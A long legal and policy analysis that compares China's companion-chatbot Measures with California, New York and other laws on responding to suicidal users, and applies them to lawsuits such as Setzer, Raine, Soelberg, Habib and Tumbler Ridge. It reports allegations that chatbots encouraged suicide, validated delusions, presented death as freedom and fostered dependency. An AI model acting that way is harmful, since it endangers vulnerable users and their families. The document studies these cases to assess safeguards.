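This case shows the appeal of the draft most clearly. The draft would have required the provider to bring a person into the conversation, as the message falsely promised, and the conversation was long enough for someone to join if staff were working at night. The final Measures would have required the provider only to contact someone. But they would have made it far more likely that a 23-year-old had a contact on file, since the draft required providers to collect those details only from minors and the elderly.

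### A message that only makes sense in context

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of conversation with Character.AI chatbots. The last one he messaged played the *Game of Thrones* character Daenerys Targaryen as his romantic partner. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which runs the platform, along with its founders and Google.

According to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, screenshots in the complaint show a chatbot asking him whether he had been considering suicide. He answered that he was worried about a painful death, and the chatbot's next reply appeared to normalise or even encourage the idea. Tech Justice Law, which represents his parents, alleges that the platform failed to activate meaningful safeguards and that the chatbot kept returning to suicide and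 to "shifting" into another dimension.

*New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) reproduces his last messages from the court's opinion, and they do not mention death. He promised to come home to the character and asked what would happen if he came home right now, and the character asked him to do it.

On its own, this message looks like a boy telling his girlfriend that he is on his way. A detector that checked one message at a time would almost certainly have missed it. A system that also checked the earlier conversation about suicide might have flagged it, but staff would then have had very little time to act.

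The earlier conversation was the better opportunity to intervene. It revealed suicidal thoughts and perhaps some thinking about how to act on them, but he may not have stated a firm intention. Under the draft, the provider would have owed him at least a preset reply and arguably a takeover. On the broader reading of the final Measures, clear danger is enough even if the user declares no intention, so the provider should have contacted his parents.

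However, the most useful Chinese rule for this case is the final Measures' ban on virtual partners for minors. A provider that knew Setzer's age could not legally have offered him this relationship. For other kinds of companion character, the final text protects a 14-year-old less than the draft did, because it requires a guardian's consent only for younger children.

### Delusions and a philosophy of death

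In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The deaths led to two suits. The executor of Adams's estate, First County Bank, sued OpenAI in a California state court. About three weeks later Emily Lyons, representing Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court.

The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports Lyons's allegations that ChatGPT told Soelberg he wasn't crazy, that computer chips had been implanted in his brain, and that people he knew were trying to assassinate him. Lyons also alleges that it eventually convinced him his mother was trying to kill him. In this account, the chatbot failed mainly by validating his delusions, and the article does not mention any statement that he intended to kill himself. The Wall Street Journal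 quoted a late message in which he wrote of being with the chatbot in another life, but a reader would need to know a good deal about him to see a suicide risk in it.

The suicide duties fit this case badly. A classifier trained on suicidal statements could give Soelberg a low score, since he was writing about other people's plans to kill him. The draft's preset reply for "high-risk tendencies" and the final rules' duty to soothe a user with extreme emotions might have applied. But a soothing reply can easily become agreement, which is what the complaint objects to. The draft's ban on emotional manipulation and the final rules' ban on catering to users excessively in ways that damage their real relationships look more relevant.

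The duty to contact someone could have been dangerous. Soelberg lived with his mother, so she might well have been his emergency contact. A call could have warned her in time to leave the house, but it could also have strengthened his belief that she was conspiring against him. A provider would need to read the conversation before choosing whom to call, and Article 13 does not require this.

Mathias Habib's case is difficult for a different reason. According to an October 2026 press release from Tech Justice Law, the 15-year-old had no history of mental health problems, and a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. His family alleges that ChatGPT, unprompted, led him over three months into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering and death was freedom.

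The release does not report that he told ChatGPT he intended to die. If he didn't, the provider might never have had to contact his parents under either version of the rules. The ban on content that glorifies suicide would matter more, because presenting death as freedom to a 15-year-old could violate it. The final Measures also ban content that could provoke extreme emotions in minors. But serious philosophy often discusses whether life is worth living, so the provider would have to distinguish a lesson on Schopenhauer from a conversation that was gradually persuading a boy to die, and neither text contains guidance on how to do this.

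### Danger to other people

Some of the newer suits concern people who told a chatbot about violence against others. The clearest example is the litigation over the February 2026 mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Edelson PC (2026), which represents families, says the complaints allege that OpenAI's leadership overruled a recommendation to notify the Canadian police about the shooter's account. The company deactivated the account but told nobody, and the shooter allegedly opened a second one and continued the same conversations. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and Sam Altman apologised publicly.

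Both versions of the crisis article mention other "extreme situations", which could cover a planned attack. But they require the provider to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, even though the police are the obvious people to call. The final article also concerns safety risks to users, so a provider could argue that it does not protect people a user threatens.

The draft's Article 23 suited this case better because it required providers to report a user with a "major safety hazard" to the authorities. The final Measures dropped that duty. The 2023 generative AI rules partly fill the gap, since they still require providers to report users they find using the service for illegal activities.

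A Florida suit seeks something like the draft's human involvement. Vandana Joshi's husband was killed in a mass shooting at Florida State University that the attacker allegedly planned with ChatGPT's help. According to Rinkerman, Joshi alleges, among other things, that OpenAI failed to build a product that would alert a human when police might need to investigate a specific plan to harm the public.

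### The duties applied case by case

The table assumes that the allegations are true and that the provider knew the user's age.

| Case | Did the content break the ban on encouraging suicide? | Was intent explicit? | Human takeover under the draft? | Contact under the final Measures? | Was there likely to be someone to call? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setzer, 14 | Probably | Arguable earlier; coded at the end | Arguable | Probably | Parents |
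| Raine, 16 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Parents |
| Shamblin, 23 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Under the final Measures, but perhaps not under the draft |
| Soelberg, 56 | Doubtful; other bans fit better | Not in the reported allegations | Probably not | Doubtful | Perhaps the mother he feared |
| Habib, 15 | Probably | Not in the reported allegations | Probably not | Probably not | Parents |
| Tumbler Ridge shooter | Not the main issue | Concerned violence against others | Arguable | Doubtful | The police mattered more |

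The duties work best in the Raine and Shamblin cases, where the users allegedly told the chatbot what they meant to do and the company's software reacted. Those cases also required the least skill from the software. The duties are weakest when the conversation itself gradually creates the danger, because most of the harm may have happened before the user states an intention, if they ever do.

### Would a call have prevented the deaths?

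A user may still die even if the provider does everything Article 13 requires. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a system detects 90% of users like Raine or Shamblin, two-thirds of the emergency contacts have working numbers, and half of those people answer in time. The provider would reach somebody in only about 30% of cases (0.9 × 0.67 × 0.5), and that person would still have to find the user and help them.

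Timing makes a large difference. Raine's parents would have had weeks to act, and the complaint gives some reason to think he would have accepted their help. In autumn 2024 he told ChatGPT he lived for his family, and he later wrote about wanting someone to stop him. Shamblin's family would have had a few hours in the middle of the night, unless the system had detected something earlier.

Setzer's parents were already worried and had confiscated his phone, but he got around that and sent his last messages. A call would have told them that he had been discussing suicide, which they didn't know. It would not have guaranteed that they could keep him from the phone, or from acting without it.

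The court cases show that companies sometimes had an opportunity to tell someone, but they also can't show how many lives a general duty to do so would save. Families sue after a death, so the court papers leave out users who wrote similar messages and survived without any intervention. They also leave out users who might have stopped confiding if they had expected a call.

### Where the lawsuits stand

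In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy combined twelve suits against OpenAI into a single California proceeding. Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) also stayed the suits until a judge could take charge of them, which paused any argument over whether the complaints were legally sound. OpenAI supported the plan, but Raine's father and First County Bank opposed it.

| Suit | Filed | Latest reported stage |
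|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | October 2024 | Settlement announced in January 2026 |
| Raine v. OpenAI | August 2025 | Part of the combined California proceeding |
| Shamblin v. OpenAI | November 2025 | Part of the combined California proceeding |
| First County Bank v. OpenAI (Adams) | December 2025 | Part of the combined California proceeding |
| Lyons v. OpenAI (Soelberg) | December 2025 | Federal judge refused to dismiss or pause it in April 2026 |
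| Habib v. OpenAI | October 2026 | Expected to join the combined proceeding |

The combined proceeding was still open in mid-October, and no trial date or ruling on the strength of the claims appears to have been reported. Others have sued in the meantime, including a Canadian mother who filed suit against OpenAI and Altman in June, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026).

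The Garcia settlement, whose terms are largely secret, ended the most advanced case before a jury could hear it. In February it was still pending while an Orlando law firm claimed a share of the fees, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

In the Lyons case, OpenAI argued that the federal court should wait for the state courts. Judge Richard Seeborg disagreed, partly because the suits involve different questions. One is whether ChatGPT caused Adams's death by encouraging delusions and violence against another person, and the other is whether it caused Soelberg's by encouraging delusions and self-harm. He did not decide either question. A similar distinction makes the Chinese duties hard to apply here, since they are much clearer about a user's own life than about anyone else's.

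### Is a chatbot's reply a product or speech?

American law usually makes it easier to sue over a defective product than over harmful words. A manufacturer can be liable for a dangerous design even if it was careful. The First Amendment strongly protects publishers, and courts have for decades dismissed claims that a song, film or game led someone to suicide or violence. Character Technologies relied on those cases when it asked the court to dismiss Garcia's suit. An article from AEI, a Washington think tank, calls the supporting precedent a "mountain". The company also argued that its users had a right to receive what the chatbots wrote.

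In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway ruled that Garcia could sue over design defects in Character.AI, but not over the ideas its characters expressed. Courts generally do not treat ideas as products, and a Connecticut court had rejected a claim over the video game *Mortal Kombat* for that reason. Conway followed a Florida court that had treated the Lyft app as a product when the claim concerned a defect in the app itself.

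A jury would probably struggle to separate a chatbot's design from its words. Failing to check a user's age is clearly a matter of design. Making a character affectionate is also a design choice, but the user experiences it entirely through words. A missing alert to parents is an easier case, because a court could require an alert without deciding what the chatbot may write. Claims based on missing safeguards like those in Article 13 may therefore be stronger than claims that object to particular sentences.

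The Free Speech Center reports that Conway was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the chatbots' output was speech. She did allow the company to invoke its users' right to receive that output. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, finds this combination odd, since the company was neither the listener nor, apparently, the publisher. The criticism is fair, because if users have a right to receive the messages as speech, a court will eventually have to explain how speech can exist without a speaker.

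That explanation won't come from Garcia's case, because Conway refused to send the question to an appeal court in July 2025 and the parties then settled. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that Joshi is contesting OpenAI's use of the First Amendment, so her case may provide it.

OpenAI has raised another defence against the Raines, under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. This law prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, so it protects a social network when one user posts a message that harms another. The defence seems a poor fit for ChatGPT, which composes its own replies, though OpenAI could argue that the replies depend on what users type and on text that other people wrote.

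Conway's ruling also bears on whether the supplier of an underlying model shares responsibility for someone else's companion app, a question the Chinese rules leave open. She allowed Garcia to argue that Google was liable as a component maker because it had allegedly contributed technology to Character.AI and taken a substantial part in integrating it. Under that approach, a company that only sold access to a model would be harder to sue than one that helped build the companion.

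### Who is legally responsible for a suicide?

Courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act, which broke the legal connection between someone else's negligence and the death. California recognises exceptions. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), an appeal court held that a negligent defendant could be liable if the negligence caused a mental condition in which the person could not control the suicidal impulse or could not understand the act. If the person could control the impulse and understand the act, the suicide still broke that connection.

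This may partly explain why the petition to combine the California cases, which the Superior Court of California granted, attributes an "AI-related delusional disorder" to almost every claimant, including Raine. The description fits Soelberg's alleged beliefs well. It fits Raine less obviously, because the complaint in his case describes anxiety, hopelessness and a growing dependence on ChatGPT, and a jury might find that he understood what he was doing.

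Some plaintiffs also base civil claims on criminal law. Four suits, including Shamblin's, allege that ChatGPT's conduct violated the California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and Shamblin's parents also allege manslaughter. If a court accepts that the company broke a criminal law designed to prevent this kind of harm, the plaintiffs can prove negligence more easily. The obstacle is showing that the company acted deliberately, since it may have wanted users to keep talking without wanting any of them to die.

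OpenAI's point about Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts is serious but not decisive, because in California a cause only has to be a substantial factor in the harm, and there can be several. A boy already at risk might still be alive if ChatGPT had replied differently. His history also makes the danger easier to foresee, at least once he told the chatbot about it.

Records of automated flags are important evidence of foreseeability. A company that flagged more than 200 messages will struggle to persuade a jury that it couldn't have known the user was at risk. But this gives companies a bad incentive not to monitor messages, since they would then have less to explain. The Chinese rules partly correct this by requiring providers to identify users at risk.

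American law does not always require people to act, even when the danger is foreseeable. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a young man who had died by suicide sued the pastors who had counselled him. The California Supreme Court held that the pastors had no legal duty to refer him to a professional. OpenAI could argue that its duty is no greater than a pastor's. The families would answer that they are suing over what ChatGPT did, not only over its failure to call for help.

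Under Article 13, a companion app provider must intervene when a mainland user is in crisis and contact someone, whether or not its chatbot contributed to the crisis. *Nally* held that the pastors had no comparable duty. However, the provider's duty comes from a regulator's rule, and the fines for breaching it are modest. The Measures do not give families a separate right to claim damages, so a family would have to rely on the Civil Code.

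### Could a Chinese family sue?

A Chinese case from before chatbots were common shows how such a claim might go. In 2010 two young men who had met through QQ, Tencent's messaging service, agreed to die together. One changed his mind and the other died. The dead man's parents sued the survivor and Tencent. A court in Lishui, Zhejiang province, held the survivor 20% responsible and Tencent 10%, because the company had not dealt with messages that invited others to join a suicide pact. In 2012 an appeal court cleared Tencent, ruling that it had no duty to check users' messages in advance.

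A companion app would find that defence harder to use today, because the relevant messages would include its own chatbot's and Article 13 now requires it to identify users at risk. The lower court's use of percentages let the judges recognise that a platform had contributed to a death without treating it as the main cause, an approach that could suit a case like Raine's.

Chinese courts may be less willing than Judge Conway to treat a chatbot as a product. In a ruling publicised in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed a claim by a user who had received false information about a university from a chatbot. It held that generative AI was a service, so the user had to prove the provider was at fault. A family could try to prove fault by showing that the provider ignored a clear statement of intent and called nobody. That would make the Measures useful in court even though they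 don't mention damages. The family would still have to show that the failure contributed to the death.

In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted two people behind the companion app Alien Chat of producing obscene material for profit, because of what its characters wrote to users. They appealed. The case concerned sexual content, not suicide, but it suggests that prosecutors will hold the people who run an app responsible for its output, at least where the criminal law is well established.

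Chinese families can also sue American companies in the United States. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a Chinese woman have sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her seizure medication. The case does not concern suicide, and it would not help a family whose child had used a Chinese app.

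As Thorbecke warned, the media might not report a Chinese court case over a chatbot and a suicide. The courts might not publish it either, since the official database of Chinese judgments added about 19 million documents in 2020 but only about 5 million in 2023. A family might also accept a private payment, or never see the messages that would give it a reason to sue. The chat history was the families' main evidence in the American cases.

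An absence of public cases would therefore be weak evidence that Chinese chatbots are safer, and somewhat better evidence that no court had yet set a well-known precedent for providers to worry about. Even a successful claim might leave little public record, because Chinese courts generally do not publish the terms when a case ends in mediation. If a family in China brought and settled a case like Garcia's, the public might never learn of it.

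## What do other countries' laws require for suicidal users?

California and New York passed laws in 2025 on how companion chatbots must respond to suicidal users, and both took effect before China's final Measures. Both state laws require a crisis referral, but neither requires a company to tell anyone else that a user is in danger. A second California law, signed in September 2026, comes closer to the Chinese duty for users under 18, though it lets companies choose a helpline instead of a parent.

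### California's crisis referral

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has applied since 1 January 2026. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is *capable* of meeting a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship across several conversations. It exempts bots used only for customer service, productivity or similar purposes, along with some video game characters and smart speakers.

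A general assistant such as ChatGPT probably falls within this definition, since it can keep up a relationship and people don't use it only for work. A man who plans his meals with an assistant for months and then writes that he intends to kill himself may therefore have more protection in California than under the final Measures, which cover only continuous emotional interaction.

In California, an operator (the American term for a provider) may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless the operator has a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include a crisis referral whenever a user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. This threshold is low enough that "Sometimes I wish I just didn't exist" would probably meet it, and the operator would have to direct the user to a hotline or text line. China's rules require the provider to answer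 the same message with soothing words and encouragement to seek help, but only if the provider sees an extreme emotion. If the user writes "I'm going to kill myself tonight", however, California still requires only the referral.

The law requires companies' annual reports to describe protocols that "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation". Read literally, this suggests that a chatbot should not discuss suicidal thoughts, even though clinicians recommend asking about them openly. The legislature probably meant harmful responses, and a chatbot can ask whether the user is safe and still give the hotline number. But a nervous company might decide it is safer for its chatbot to avoid the subject.

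Operators must publish details of their protocol on their websites. From 1 July 2027 they must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention will post the data online. The Chinese rules require no such publication.

The figures will be hard to interpret, though. If the illustrative app with a million weekly users issued one referral per alert, it would report about 589,000 referrals a year, and only 12% would have gone to users at risk. A rise in referrals could mean more distress, more users or a more sensitive detector. The law requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation, but it limits the report to the listed items, so an operator cannot include how many people used the service or how many referrals were false alarms.

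SB 243 relies on private lawsuits for enforcement. Anyone injured by a violation can seek an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. A family suing over a missing referral would have to show that its absence contributed to the harm, which is difficult because little evidence shows that referrals lead people to call. An operator whose chatbot gave the referral every time would have met this requirement even if the chatbot did nothing else to help. The family could still bring other claims, such as negligence, because the statute leaves duties under other laws in place.

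### When California requires notice to a parent

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. The legislature named it after Adam Raine, and its main duties begin on 1 July 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators that admit users under 18 must give them crisis referrals within the service. If an operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must also do at least one of these:

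1. Notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, as soon as practicable, unless this risks serious harm to the child. The operator must tell the child that it is notifying the parent.
2. Give the child a quick way to connect directly with 988, the national crisis line, or an equivalent helpline.

An operator can therefore choose the helpline and not notify the parents. *A Victory for Children*, a California State Senate press release from the bill's three authors, describes a stronger bill, listing "notice to a parent" among the requirements when there is a credible threat. An earlier version did have a firmer duty, which a June 2026 committee analysis from the California Legislature describes as notice to a linked parent within 12 hours of a child's account showing a substantial risk of harm.

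Business groups opposed the bill while legislators were amending it. According to a later California State Assembly analysis, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill's obligations overly prescriptive and burdensome, and a group representing start-ups objected to the cost. It is unclear whether their pressure led to the helpline option. There is also a reasonable case for that option, since some children will talk to a counsellor but not to their parents.

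Another section of Adam's Law requires an operator to notify a parent as soon as practicable, if it can, when it knows from a child's conversations that the child has died or seriously self-harmed. The operator can't offer a helpline instead, so the duty to tell a parent is strongest after the child has come to harm. If the law had applied to Adam Raine's case, the photographs of injuries he allegedly showed ChatGPT could have triggered this duty weeks before his death.

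The words "if practicable" matter because the law does not require every child to link an account to a parent's, so an operator may not know who the parents are. China's compulsory emergency contact is more useful in such cases.

California handles dangerous parents better than China does, but only before a child seriously self-harms. Its provision on notice of an imminent threat has an exception for children whom the notice would put at risk. The section on notice after serious self-harm does not repeat the exception, so a girl who has hurt herself because her father beats her could face the same problem as under Article 13. An operator could argue that notifying a violent father isn't practicable, but the legislature should have written the exception into both provisions.

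Adam's Law also requires operators to keep records, for at least three years after such a notice or discovery, of conversations that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it. These records would give families a better chance of learning what happened. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A single negligent failure that affected 1,000 children could cost an operator $5 million, far more than the highest fine in the final Measures. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can also sue over breaches of the crisis protocol.

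### New York, Oregon and Washington

New York's law, Article 47 of its General Business Law, took effect on 5 November 2025. The section reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires an AI companion to have a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal ideation or expressions of self-harm. When it detects them, it must refer the user to a service such as the 988 crisis line. A company that tried to detect these signs but missed an obscure hint could defend itself by showing that its efforts were reasonable.

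New York defines an AI companion more narrowly than California does. *New York Senate Bill S3008C*, as reproduced by AGORA, defines it as a system that simulates a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A general assistant that never brings up the user's feelings unprompted might fall outside this definition.

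Only the state attorney general can enforce Article 47. Xin Yanyan (辛) of Fudan University notes that fines can reach $15,000 a day and that legislators dropped an earlier plan for private lawsuits over concerns about excessive litigation. Two days of fines at that rate would roughly equal the highest Chinese fine. The money goes to a suicide prevention fund, not to the user's family.

A second New York law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, prohibits twelve categories of "unsafe" companion features for minors and for users whose age the operator hasn't checked. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that the prohibited behaviour includes encouraging self-harm and pretending to be human. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

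This law covers far more chatbots than Article 47. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) quotes its definition, which includes any generative AI that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" through natural language. A customer service or research tool is exempt only if it cannot respond on topics outside its stated purpose. A company can test for this before releasing a homework helper, whereas China's exemption depends on how a pupil's exchanges with the helper develop.

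Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225 take effect on the same day. According to Just Security, both laws focus on suicide, self-harm and sexual exploitation. For minors, they also address manipulative tactics such as reward loops and messages in which the chatbot acts as if the user were abandoning it. Such a message could be especially harmful to someone who already believes they are a burden.

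More states may pass companion chatbot laws. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) mapped these laws in June, along with bills still before other legislatures. Until more states act, a user's protection will depend partly on where they live, whereas the Chinese rules cover the whole mainland.

### Federal investigations without a federal law

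Congress does not appear to have enacted a law on companion chatbots by early December 2026. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bipartisan bill to protect children from them in 2025, but *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) described Congress in late October as "doing little to regulate AI". President Trump has also warned states not to regulate AI. States have also turned to their existing consumer protection laws, and eight sued OpenAI in October, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults.

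The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, began an inquiry in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they evaluated the safety of their chatbots as companions, limited harm to children and teenagers, and informed users and parents of the risks. The FTC used its power to study an industry, which it can do without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Nearly a year later, the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action, according to Just Security.

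The FTC has since gone further, confirming in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Those incidents could include failures to help suicidal users, and a company that advertised protections it didn't have could be liable for deception. But a subpoena can't create a general duty to refer users to a hotline, let alone to call their families.

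### Laws in Europe and Australia

The European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that manipulate people, or exploit vulnerabilities due to their age, disability or social situation, where this distorts their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that steadily talked a severely depressed user towards suicide might break this rule, but one that failed to notice the user's despair probably would not. The Act also requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, but does not specifically require them to respond to a suicidal user.

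Under Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, services that children are likely to use must keep them from seeing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. Parliament wrote the Act mainly for search engines and services where users see one another's posts, so whether the 2023 text covers a private conversation with a chatbot depends on the chatbot's features.

Australia's industry codes address companion chatbots more directly. Since March 2026, they have required services with a high enough risk of producing sexual or self-harm material to check users' ages or otherwise keep that material from children.

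These three laws mainly govern what the AI produces, so they resemble China's ban on harmful content more than its crisis duties. A 15-year-old who writes that she intends to die needs a response as well as protection from harmful content, but none of the three laws appears to require a staff member to join her conversation or a company to call her parents.

### Does any other law require a person or a call?

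The table compares the Chinese texts with the American laws whose crisis duties are most specific.

| | China's draft | Final Measures | California, SB 243 | California, Adam's Law | New York, Article 47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered services | AI that simulates a person and interacts emotionally | The same, if the emotional interaction is continuous | Chatbots capable of meeting social needs | The same chatbots, for users under 18 | Chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship |
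| Trigger for the strongest response | Explicit intent or another extreme situation | Explicit intent, another extreme situation or major property loss | Any expression of suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm | Credible and imminent threat; separate duty after serious self-harm or death | Suicidal ideation or an expression of self-harm |
| Required reply | Preset reply for high-risk tendencies | Soothing words for extreme emotions; help in a crisis | Crisis referral | Crisis referral | Crisis referral |
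| Human in the conversation | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required; a direct helpline connection is one option | Not required |
| Contact with relatives | Guardian or emergency contact | Guardian or emergency contact | Not required | Linked parent or helpline; a parent after serious self-harm or death, if practicable | Not required |
| Reporting | Security assessment to the regulator | Security assessment to the regulator | Public protocol; annual referral figures from July 2027 | Public safety policy; audits for larger operators | None |
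| Enforcement | Existing penalties, warnings or suspension | Existing penalties, warnings, suspension or fines | Private lawsuits | Public prosecutors and lawsuits by harmed children | Attorney general |

None of the foreign laws in this comparison requires a person to take over the conversation. The helpline option in Adam's Law comes closest, but the child has to accept the connection and talk to someone outside the app. This avoids the shock of a stranger appearing in a private chat, which Jeremy Daum raised as an objection to the Chinese draft, but it leaves a child who doesn't want to talk to anyone with only the chatbot.

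Among these laws, only China's requires the operator to contact someone about a suicidal adult. If the 35-year-old with a virtual partner lived in California or New York, the operator would have to give him a crisis referral, but these laws would not require it to contact his sister.

The American laws are better at the earlier stage, before a user states an intention, because they require a referral to an outside service for suicidal thoughts, whether or not the user's emotions are "extreme". China could adopt that referral without changing its rule on when to call a user's family. An American state could add an optional emergency contact for adults without copying the Chinese requirement that everyone supply one.

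### Instructions in advance or lawsuits afterwards

Singer and Sheehan describe the Chinese and American approaches as parallel experiments. In their account, the Chinese draft prescribed specific interventions and put the CAC in charge of enforcing them. California gave companies more freedom over how to reduce the risk of self-harm, but they could be held liable for damages if something went wrong. Singer and Sheehan suggest that liability may work best for continuing harms to individuals, and technical requirements for larger-scale threats.

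Suicide seems to belong in their first category, which favours California's approach. Liability has an advantage here because a company that fears a lawsuit has a reason to prevent deaths by any method that works, not just to complete the steps an inspector would check. Courts can also examine the actual conversation.

Damages from a lawsuit come too late for the person who died, and the family may get nothing if it never finds the messages, can't prove causation or sues a start-up with no money. The prospect of a lawsuit protects later users only if companies expect to lose. A rule that requires a working crisis response before launch could protect the first user too, if somebody checks that it works.

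Chinese oversight doesn't yet guarantee that check, because it relies heavily on assessments that providers write themselves and don't have to publish. California's annual figures will be crude, but journalists and researchers will be able to use them to compare companies and ask, for example, why one issues ten times as many referrals per user as another.

The contrast that Singer and Sheehan drew in February 2026 has also become less sharp. China dropped human takeover and preset replies from the final text. California has since added requirements through Adam's Law, under which operators must assess risks to children before releasing a chatbot and document how they addressed those risks. The law's default settings for children limit a single session to one hour and total use to two hours a day.

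Adam's Law also requires independent audits, with the first due by 2029 for existing chatbots. Operators with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. Many specialised companion apps probably earn less than that, and companion apps did much worse than most of the general assistants in Liao and colleagues' tests, so California's early audits may miss some of the chatbots that respond worst to crises.

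### Surveillance and censorship

Detecting suicidal users requires software to read private conversations, under New York's duty to detect as much as under China's duty to identify risks. After detection, a New York operator must show the user a message, while a Chinese provider must also tell someone else once the user states an intention to die. California's official reports protect users the most, because they must not contain personal information.

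The surveillance is more troubling in China because the CAC, which requires companies to look for signs of despair, also enforces political controls on speech. Its generative AI rules require companies to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". Suppose a man loses his job after criticising a local official and becomes suicidal. To explain why, he has to type the criticism into a system that the government requires the company to monitor. He may leave it out, or not write at all.

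The final Measures reduce this risk by dropping the draft's duty to report users with a "major safety hazard", but other Chinese laws still require companies to assist the police. A sensible safeguard would let providers use crisis data only to help the user and test the crisis system. This safeguard would protect users better if a body other than the CAC could enforce it.

Companies can challenge American chatbot laws under the First Amendment. Xin points to court decisions that protected computer code as speech and gave social media platforms a right to editorial discretion. These decisions make it harder for legislators to control how a chatbot behaves. A short notice with a hotline number is probably easier to defend than a ban on excessive flattery, because it doesn't restrict the rest of the conversation. This may be one reason American legislators started with referrals.

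### Should the law regulate the relationship itself?

Xin contrasts American laws, which leave the relationship to the user, with the Chinese draft, which tried to shape it. This difference helps explain why only the Chinese rules involve an adult's relatives. The draft treated users as part of a circle of family and friends rather than as individuals deciding alone.

The history of SB 243 gives Xin some support. Its first version would have required operators to take reasonable steps against rewarding minors at unpredictable intervals, a technique that can encourage compulsive use. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued there was too little evidence of addiction to justify government intervention. Legislators removed the provision. They also removed a requirement for independent audits after technology and business groups objected to the cost and doubted the benefit.

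But Xin compared these laws with the Chinese draft before California passed Adam's Law. That law restores audits and requires reasonable measures to stop chatbots from expressing romantic interest in children, flattering them excessively or encouraging them to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. California now regulates children's relationships with chatbots, but Xin's contrast still holds for adults, whom these American laws protect mainly through disclosure and crisis referrals.

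In a later Fudan report, Xin and colleagues question whether the law should assume a "rational person". An AI companion learns what comforts a user and adapts, so telling the user once that it is an AI may do little to preserve their judgment. They propose regulating vulnerability as it develops, including through "protective friction", deliberate interruptions that make harmful use less automatic.

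Their argument is strongest in a suicidal crisis, because a hotline notice works only if someone in despair decides to use it, and people often refuse help when they need it most. It is weaker as a reason to control ordinary adult relationships with chatbots, since an adult can enjoy a virtual partner, understand that it is software and not want officials to judge whether the attachment is healthy. Xin accepts that values conflict and that China still has to balance protection and autonomy.

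Just Security praises China's final Measures for treating emotional dependency as a risk at every age, even when the chatbot never mentions self-harm. It argues that the United States should do the same, ideally through federal law, but does not recommend copying the Chinese system because American politics, institutions and speech protections are too different.

Its main criticism is that companies applied the Chinese rules unevenly. If users moved from the largest platforms to smaller apps that were slower to comply, regulators would again be acting only after harm appeared, which checks before launch were supposed to prevent.

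Regulating dependency could help prevent suicides because it applies earlier than any duty to respond to a crisis. Someone who still sees friends has more people who might notice that something is wrong. But no one has shown that the Chinese provisions reduce suicidal thoughts or deaths, and abruptly removing an AI companion could hurt the people most attached to it. A law against creating dependency should therefore also require companies to withdraw a companion gradually and offer human support to users who take the loss badly.
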